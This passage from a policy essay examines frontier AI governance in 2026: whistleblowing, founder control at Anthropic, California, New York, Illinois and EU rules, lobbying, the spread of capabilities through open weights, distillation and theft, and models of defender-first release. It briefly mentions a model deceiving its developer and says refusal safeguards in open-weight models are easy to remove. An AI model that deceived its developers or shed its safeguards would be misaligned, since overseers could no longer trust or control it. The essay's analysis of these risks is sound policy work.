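This reduces the board's dependence on executives for information, but it leaves several gaps. SB 53's new protection does not cover contractors, or an engineer outside safety work who notices a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers that engineer if the company appears to have broken a law, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. The new protection also does not cover going to the press. And a report does not suspend a release, so directors might receive a quarterly briefing weeks after the model is public.

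Secrecy agreements can discourage people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the obligation.

The European Union extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. It also protects contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go public. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect contractors, and it would cover warnings about serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. This has applied to Anthropic's staff since the company's public offering, and they could use it if they believed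 the company had misled investors about safety.

### The case for and against founder control

Founders who cannot be outvoted can withhold a profitable model for safety reasons without fearing dismissal. Ordinary shareholders may prefer to take the risk, and in most companies they can replace directors who refuse. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes its founders as "stewards of our mission". The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their financial reason to hurry. Anthropic has also shown some willingness to wait. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and delayed a training run that November.

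The same freedom allows founders to ignore good advice. If they wrongly believe a model is safe, shareholders cannot correct them, and giving away most of their shares does not reduce their votes. Requiring four of seven founders to agree offers some protection, but they may all make the same mistakes. Anthropic's seven all came from OpenAI, and two are siblings.

Whether founders use their freedom for safety depends on who they are and what they believe, and both can change. Lichtenberg cites research in which technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market. Stock returns don't measure how carefully founders handle risks to the public. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic in its filing treats most proposals for slowing AI development as steps the whole industry would have to take together.

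Anthropic's founders can outvote a shareholder who objects to delaying a release, but the company must still pay for computing while a finished model earns nothing. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Nearly all of the total is for computing and infrastructure. Some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment, although Zinner found no evidence that they have used these rights to pressure the company.

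## What the law requires before deployment

As of December 2026, no American AI law requires a developer with several billion dollars in yearly revenue to get anyone's permission before releasing a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer's own tests show that the model can give someone without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer could add safeguards and test again, withhold the model, or release it anyway. The European Union does not require permission either, but officials there can act against the model once it is on the market.

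| Law | Before public release | Before internal use | Who could forbid the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow a published safety framework; publish a summary of the risk assessment by the day of release | Follow the framework; send the state regular summaries of internal-use risk | Nobody in advance |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Nobody in advance |
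| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Nobody in advance |
| US federal government | Nothing; a review of up to 30 days is voluntary | Nothing | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Little, if the use is purely internal | The European Commission, after release |

### California

SB 53 applies in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so the imagined developer's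 test result probably counts.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. The developer therefore can't dismiss the result by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help. Several companies' own safety frameworks are looser on this point.

Before release, the developer must have a published framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both when deciding whether to deploy. It must also follow this framework, which it writes itself. Releasing such a model without tested safeguards would therefore break the law if the framework forbids it, but could be legal if the framework allows the chief executive to accept the remaining risk.

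The developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish the report on the day it releases the model, so the public may not learn of the danger until then. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety.

The state may get no earlier warning. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but an alarming test result does not count as one. An incident generally involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

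The rules for internal use are weaker still. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model to work on its own software without publishing a transparency report. The company's framework must cover extensive internal use. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It doesn't have to send a summary before the work begins, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

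A developer with $400 million in revenue and the same test result would have fewer duties. It could not make materially false statements about the risk, but it would not need a framework, and its transparency report could cover only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. The exemption protects small firms from paperwork, but the public may hear less about a dangerous model from a developer with fewer assets to lose.

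California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in less than eight minutes. Bad publicity or a later lawsuit could cost a company far more, and a published risk summary would be useful evidence in that lawsuit. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

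### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

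The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the imagined developer could file one without mentioning biological weapons. The statements go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can ask for further information and has broad power to make rules, so the requirement may grow. The legislature would probably have to grant clearer power before the statement could become a safety approval.

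Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed starts the audits in 2028. It lets the auditor see unredacted documents, and it bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving a fee that depends on the result. It also requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

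These audits would make it harder for a developer to secretly ignore its own framework. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, and a developer can comply while releasing a dangerous model if its framework allows the release. A developer could also release a model just after one audit, almost a year before the next. The auditor can recommend changes but cannot delay a deployment.

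### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the EU threshold, and it may know this before training ends.

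In Europe the imagined developer would have to reduce the danger as well as disclose it. The act requires developers of such models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it does not set a limit on how much risk may remain. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to define acceptable risk and to hold back any model that exceeds it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

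The Commission can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion. This is a much stronger threat than a $1 million penalty, but it comes after the release. A developer can recall a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights have been published.

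The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. A company that uses an unreleased model only for its own research has few obligations under the act, even if that model is more capable than any it sells.

### The voluntary federal review

The Trump administration first directly addressed pre-deployment evaluation in a June 2026 executive order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The order came about two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. President Donald Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). That draft already described the government's screening of models as voluntary. The version signed on 2 June kept an early-access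 period and added a ban on mandatory licensing (The Washington Times, 2026).

Ropes & Gray describes how the review is meant to work. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the development of classified benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities, and the agency's director decides which models cross the threshold. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can fix weaknesses early.

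The imagined developer might fall outside this system, because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities and a model that helps with biological weapons could score low on them. If the model did qualify, the developer could still refuse the review. It could also accept the review, hear on day 29 that officials consider the model dangerous, and release it the next day.

The order set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for the framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The framework's performance is hard to judge because the criteria are classified. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models qualify, whether a company declined to take part, or whether a review changed a release. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold.

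A voluntary review may still influence developers. Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could make the framework an informal standard and put pressure on companies that stay out. If a model later caused harm, a court might ask why its developer had skipped a review that competitors accepted. The White House accord of September 2026 added commitments, but such promises do not give officials the power to stop a release.

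### What lawmakers removed, blocked or delayed

In 2024, California came close to adopting a much stronger law, SB 1047. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It would also have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and safeguards subject to outside audit. Under the bill, the imagined developer would have had to reduce the risk to a reasonable level before releasing its model or using it internally.

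Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they operated in risky settings, and that it could give the public false confidence when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

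An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of deployment included the developer's own use, except for training and evaluation. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the prohibition among the provisions the legislature passed.

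Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. In both states, the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployment, and the governor's intervention led to a duty to publish instead.

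President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with federal officials. In 2024 the imagined developer would have had to report its finding about biological weapons. The order did not give officials the power to block a release, but they could have tried to persuade the company to wait. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the voluntary review of 2026 does not restore the reporting duty.

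In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. If it had become law, California, New York and Illinois might have been unable to enforce the laws they have since passed.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, which could also lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. The Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit that xAI brought against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That case concerns algorithmic discrimination and has little to do with the release of dangerous frontier models.

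Europe has slowed down too. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, about two months late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products. Because those rules cover particular applications, the delay would affect a company that uses AI to screen job applicants much more than the imagined developer, whose duties already apply.

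### Preemption and the new Congress

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A moratorium alone would remove the imagined developer's state duties without replacing them, but a federal law that required safety tests and let officials act on the results could control the developer more tightly than any state does now.

In March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard. According to Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress in early June proposed a federal framework that would temporarily displace certain state AI laws. A later Senate draft would both preempt state laws and create a power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals had displaced the three states' frontier laws by early December.

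The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so supporters of preempting state laws will have to start again and probably offer stronger federal rules in exchange. Trump can veto a bill that goes further than the administration wants. A stalemate would leave the state laws in place, which would suit people who think those laws are better than nothing and frustrate those who want one national rule, strict or lenient.

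State laws leave room for federal rules. California may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rule by following a federal one that is at least as strict, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Illinois also requires that the federal rule include outside audits. These provisions avoid duplicate paperwork while keeping each state's protections in place until a federal replacement exists. Within Illinois, cities can no longer regulate frontier models.

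### The case for fewer rules

Opponents of these laws worry first about innovation. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Google argued in a submission to the White House that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and often ignored the damage misguided rules can do to science and competitiveness. A badly written law could block a model that might have helped cure a disease, and nobody would know about the loss.

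Competition with China makes this argument urgent. Senator Ted Cruz says the United States will win by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sacks argued that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. On this view, an American rule cannot stop a dangerous capability from appearing and can only change who has it first, and an authoritarian government might use it for surveillance or war.

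Companies also object to having to follow many states' laws at once. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of laws could slow innovation, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. The objection is fair for AI law as a whole but weaker for frontier models, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same basic template. A company can write one framework for all three, though it must still handle different reporting deadlines, two disclosure statements and one state's audit. That is a modest burden for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if thirty more states each added a requirement.

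Another objection is that the rules are premature. Legislators may choose the wrong threshold or write today's testing methods into law just as better ones arrive. This was part of Newsom's and Hochul's complaints. The California Assembly committee described the opposite danger, that if capabilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm. A transparency law is one way to address both dangers, because it produces evidence without fixing a technical standard, but it does little if a catastrophe is the first clear evidence.

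### Abiri's reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects and answers many of these statements. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that gaining time on a rival country always protects a nation better than the oversight it gives up. If each country removes its safeguards to get ahead of the others, all of them end up less safe. Abiri grants that national security matters, but argues that deregulation would deliver it only if three assumptions all hold.

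Moving faster may not give a country a lasting lead in AI. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. If a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up its safeguards to move faster gains very little.

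These figures may exaggerate how fast China caught up. When the best models approach a perfect score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is much better at harder tasks. A short lead could also be decisive if it came at the right moment. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

Regulation is also less effective when competitors catch up quickly. If a Chinese developer can match the imagined developer's model in six months, an American ban on releasing that model delays the danger by about six months. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers catch up largely by learning from American releases, because the ban would then slow them too. Six months could still be useful if governments spent the time preparing, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

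Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up development, in reply to a second assumption, that regulation slows it enough to matter in the race. In Britain, companies that tested financial products in a regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial with real customers, received authorisation 40% faster than usual. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after reforms that included fixed deadlines.

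Both examples compare a better form of regulation with a worse one. They do not show that companies move faster with regulation than without it, which is the comparison that matters to a developer that faces no approval process today. A 9.9-month review would also be very long for an AI model. Some of Abiri's other evidence is less relevant, such as a survey about digital assets like cryptocurrencies, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth. He also includes evidence against his own view. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on American banks, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

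The evidence from China is more useful because it concerns AI directly. Chinese rules have required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited roughly six months for approval. Sacks's assumption that China would not restrain its own companies was wrong, at least for public services. But Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork became standard, and another scholar he cites calls China's approach lenient. The rules are also partly about political content, so a company can be delayed for months over what its chatbot says about the Communist Party without anyone testing whether it helps with biological weapons.

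The last assumption is that being first makes a country safer despite the risks of hurried deployment. Abiri argues that removing safeguards increases the danger the race was supposed to reduce, and that this holds over three periods. Soon, AI could enable cyberattacks and misinformation on a much larger scale. Later, it could help small groups make biological weapons. Eventually, companies might deploy systems that nobody can control.

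When applied to the imagined developer, the argument is most persuasive about terrorism, because a lead over China offers little protection against a terrorist who uses an American model. It is less persuasive about hacking, where early access to the best model lets defenders repair their software before attackers find the flaws. The June order is designed to use that advantage, and a rule that delayed defenders as long as attackers would remove it.

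Abiri's argument works best against the extreme position he defines, but few of the people he quotes clearly hold that no safeguard is ever worth a month's delay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and SB 53 arguably fits that description. Someone can reject the Regulation Sacrifice and still think a particular rule does more harm than good. The dispute is then about whether the government should be able to delay a release, and for how long. Evidence from banks and drug companies can only partly settle that question.

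### Money and influence

Abiri also argues that the belief persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. The industry's spending is consistent with his claim about companies. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, raised about $125 million that year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

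Some of the money supports stricter rules, so a total for "the AI industry" would combine spending for and against them. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta's lobbying total covers privacy, child safety and competition as well as AI.

The spending figures show who can afford to be heard, but not what the money changed. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so a legislator who takes industry money and votes against a safety bill might have voted the same way without it. Money does not always decide the outcome. Large technology companies lobbied for the ten-year moratorium, and only one senator voted to keep it. The RAISE Act is consistent with industry money having an effect, because it lost its deployment ban after companies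 objected. However, Governor Hochul gave a reason that a governor could sincerely hold, and the spending figures cannot show whether she was persuaded or pressured.

Political spending may also deter some legislators from introducing AI bills, an effect that voting records don't show. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could see that sponsoring such a bill might bring a well-funded opponent, whatever happened in that race.

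Personal access leaves even less of a record. If the reports about the May 2026 executive order are right, a few phone calls helped delay and narrow the federal government's main policy on testing frontier models, and their effect would not appear in any total of lobbying or campaign spending.

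## How powerful models reach more actors

State and European laws apply to developers that officials can identify and fine. But other developers usually catch up within months, so stopping one company may only delay the danger. The value of that delay depends on who else can get the capability and how soon.

### Four routes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways an actor can obtain a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The actor can download a model that someone else has published, steal the weights, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can also train a comparable model independently, which becomes cheaper over time.

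| Route | What the receiving actor needs | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | A download, and chips to run the model | Nothing about copies that others have saved |
| Distillation | Many answers from the stronger model, a model of its own to train, chips and engineers | Close suspicious accounts, or keep the model private |
| Theft | A hacker or an insider, then chips to run the model | Secure the weights beforehand |
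| Cheaper training | Chips, data and skilled staff, in smaller amounts each year | Keep its methods secret |

Open weights are free, but running them can require costly hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, which most individuals and small organisations would have to rent. The smaller version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as many laptops have. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls quickly. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

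Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, according to Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation campaign against Anthropic. A developer can block distillation by keeping a model private, because rivals then have no access to the answers they would copy.

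Keeping a model private does not prevent theft. A thief gets the developer's current model, even if the developer considers it too dangerous to release, and has no reason to announce the theft. If a company withholds a model but guards it badly, the company and the thief may be the only ones who have it.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a later developer may need much less computing power to train a model nearly as capable as an earlier one. Training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, took about an eleventh as many operations and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index of general capability (148 against 150). The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and distillation may explain part of the difference. But if the estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 falls below the European Union's threshold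 of 10^25 operations, and both models fall below the American threshold of 10^26. A law based on training operations can therefore miss a model nearly as capable as one it was meant to cover.

These routes can also combine. A developer that has caught up by distillation can publish its model's weights, making the model available to people who couldn't have distilled one themselves. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer with the capability decides whether everyone gets it.

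### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the newest closed model that the best open model has caught up with. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

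Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open model in its July 2026 results was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

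CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability was close to that of one from December 2025.

In the latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this result does not show that the gap has widened since July.

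These figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The leading closed developers also don't release all their best models, so outsiders can't compare open models with the unreleased ones. AISI's method has a smaller bias toward overstating the gap, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

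In late October an open developer briefly came much closer to the leading closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot has since put the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face, where its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The near-tie lasted about two weeks, until Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in November.

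Other companies publish strong models too. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) places recent models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi behind Kimi on the same index. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Developers on three continents now publish weights, so no single government can stop the practice.

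### Safeguards in open models

Once a model's weights are public, its main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says is often easy to undo. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of recent open models.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop tools for attacking software and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But CAISI also found that the model may resist some forms of manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

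Cost is another weak barrier. At advertised prices, running one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it did not get as far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

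Moonshot tried a different safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company says it reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, partly by cutting hacking data. This method tries to leave the skill out of the model, whereas training a model to refuse requests leaves the skill in place. If it works, restoring the skill would take data and expertise that a casual criminal may lack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that outsiders could not check its numbers until the weights came out. The method may also leave some hacking skill in place, since Franzen lists software security among the model's strengths, and finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to exploit.

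### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model is based on the premise that withholding an AI model delays only actors who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights or distil a model, but defenders with little money, such as a small hospital, usually can't. Withholding the AI model could then delay the hospital longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

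Commey represents this with a rate, λ, at which each group finds an adequate substitute. If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a group has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the model at once raises that chance to 1, so release adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries get a substitute for the model at a rate of λ = 0.95 a year and defenders at λ = 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of already having a substitute and a defender about 50%. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), releasing it then adds 0.39 to the adversary's capability and 0.50 to the defender's. Opportunistic attackers with little skill or money have almost no other route, so release adds nearly the full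 1 to their capability, and withholding delays them most.

Release can also add more to adversaries than to defenders. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds about 3.7 times as much.

Commey then compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it. Under a defender-first policy, chosen defenders get it early and everyone else gets the weights later. The developer can instead publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not bother or know how. To see when each policy is best, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

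| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate casual misuse, and many defenders who make good use of the model | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | More casual misuse, but broad access is still valuable | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Severe casual misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
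| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little casual misuse, so that safeguards mostly get in the way | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the range of values Commey chose to try, because none of the main quantities comes from data, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range and in 32.3% with a wider one, where it is almost level with safeguarded open weights. Commey also treats irreversible harm as a fairly small one-time loss. Someone who thinks a published model could help cause a pandemic would enter a much larger loss, and if it is large enough, controlled access is best however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

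Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so that withholding has no effect on it, publishing is not automatically better. In that case, safeguarded open weights beat controlled access only if

Δh + Δb − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δh is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, Δb is the other yearly benefits, and Δm is the yearly harm from added casual misuse. ΔI is the extra irreversible loss, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The state's own capability does not appear because it is the same either way.

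Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but the most likely substitute today is another company's open-weight model, which becomes available to both on the same day. The advantage then goes to whoever can use it first. The hospital without 64 chips may still be behind because it lacks hardware and staff, and publishing one more large model would not help it much.

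Developers' own interests can also lead them to choose the wrong release policy. A company that sells access to a hosted model may withhold the weights for longer than is good for everyone else, while one that gains when others build on its model may publish them too readily because the harm from misuse falls on outsiders.

### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic used a defender-first policy with Mythos Preview, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help before any public release. A policy like this gives defenders a real head start only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

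P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's main values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If the defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and the adversaries fast (λ = 4), it works only 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

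In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine the same policy as a game. A developer first decides when each side gets its new model. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or repair one to three software flaws, in rounds that each represent a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker can also study a shipped repair to work out what it fixed.

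Giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much, because the defender's path is longer. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly change. Withholding the new model from everyone does not give the defender an advantage either. But if defenders have Mythos Preview for 24 weeks while attackers still use the previous model, the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

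Landolt and colleagues tested this conclusion on four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For each upgrade, they drew 150 sets of success rates for the steps. Giving defenders the model first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

The success rates came from five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by the language model GPT-5.1 and given the same test results. The draws reflect how much the five disagreed, so they don't account for any error the five shared, which is a serious possibility when all five are the same model. The game covers only hacking, and Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week's delay costs the developer. They tried a range of values, and a higher cost shortens the best head start.

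The result also depends on the game's assumption that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer releases the model, with no theft, leak or rival open model to help them. The measured lag of open models gives a rough idea of how realistic this is. The 24-week head start is about five and a half months, so it lasts its full length if an open model catches up after seven months. If one catches up after four, attackers have an equivalent model about six weeks before the head start is due to end. In a version of the game with a single flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks, which is shorter than either lag.

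Giving defenders a head start is less promising in biology. Amodei worries that attackers with a capable enough model might act quickly, while defending the population against a new pandemic virus takes years even in the best case. A head start of a few months could not close that gap, so evidence that the policy works for software is little help in deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous biological skills.

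### The dispute of July 2026

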